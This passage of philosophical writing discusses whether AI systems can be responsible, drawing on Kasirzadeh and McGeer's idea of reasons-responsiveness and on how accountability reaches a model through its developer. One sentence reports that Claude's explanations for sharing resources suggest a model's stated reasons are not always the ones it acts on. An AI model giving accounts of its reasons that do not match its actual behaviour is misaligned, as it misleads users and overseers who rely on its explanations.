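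A machine with real skills might itself be responsible in a basic sense. Skilled people understand why one way of acting is better than another, can explain what they did, and can use criticism to do better. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call this being *reasons-responsive*, and leave open whether learning systems can achieve it. Moral responsibility would also require responding to moral reasons. Language models can give reasons, but Claude's explanations for sharing resources suggest that the reasons a model gives aren't always the ones it acts on.

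Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that holding someone to account is partly meant to improve how they act. That might work on a machine that can't suffer or feel remorse, although many people would object that blaming such a machine makes no sense. For most current language models, though, the feedback would have to go through the developer. A user can correct a model during a conversation, but the correction doesn't usually change its weights, so the next user will meet the same dispositions unless the developer trains them out.
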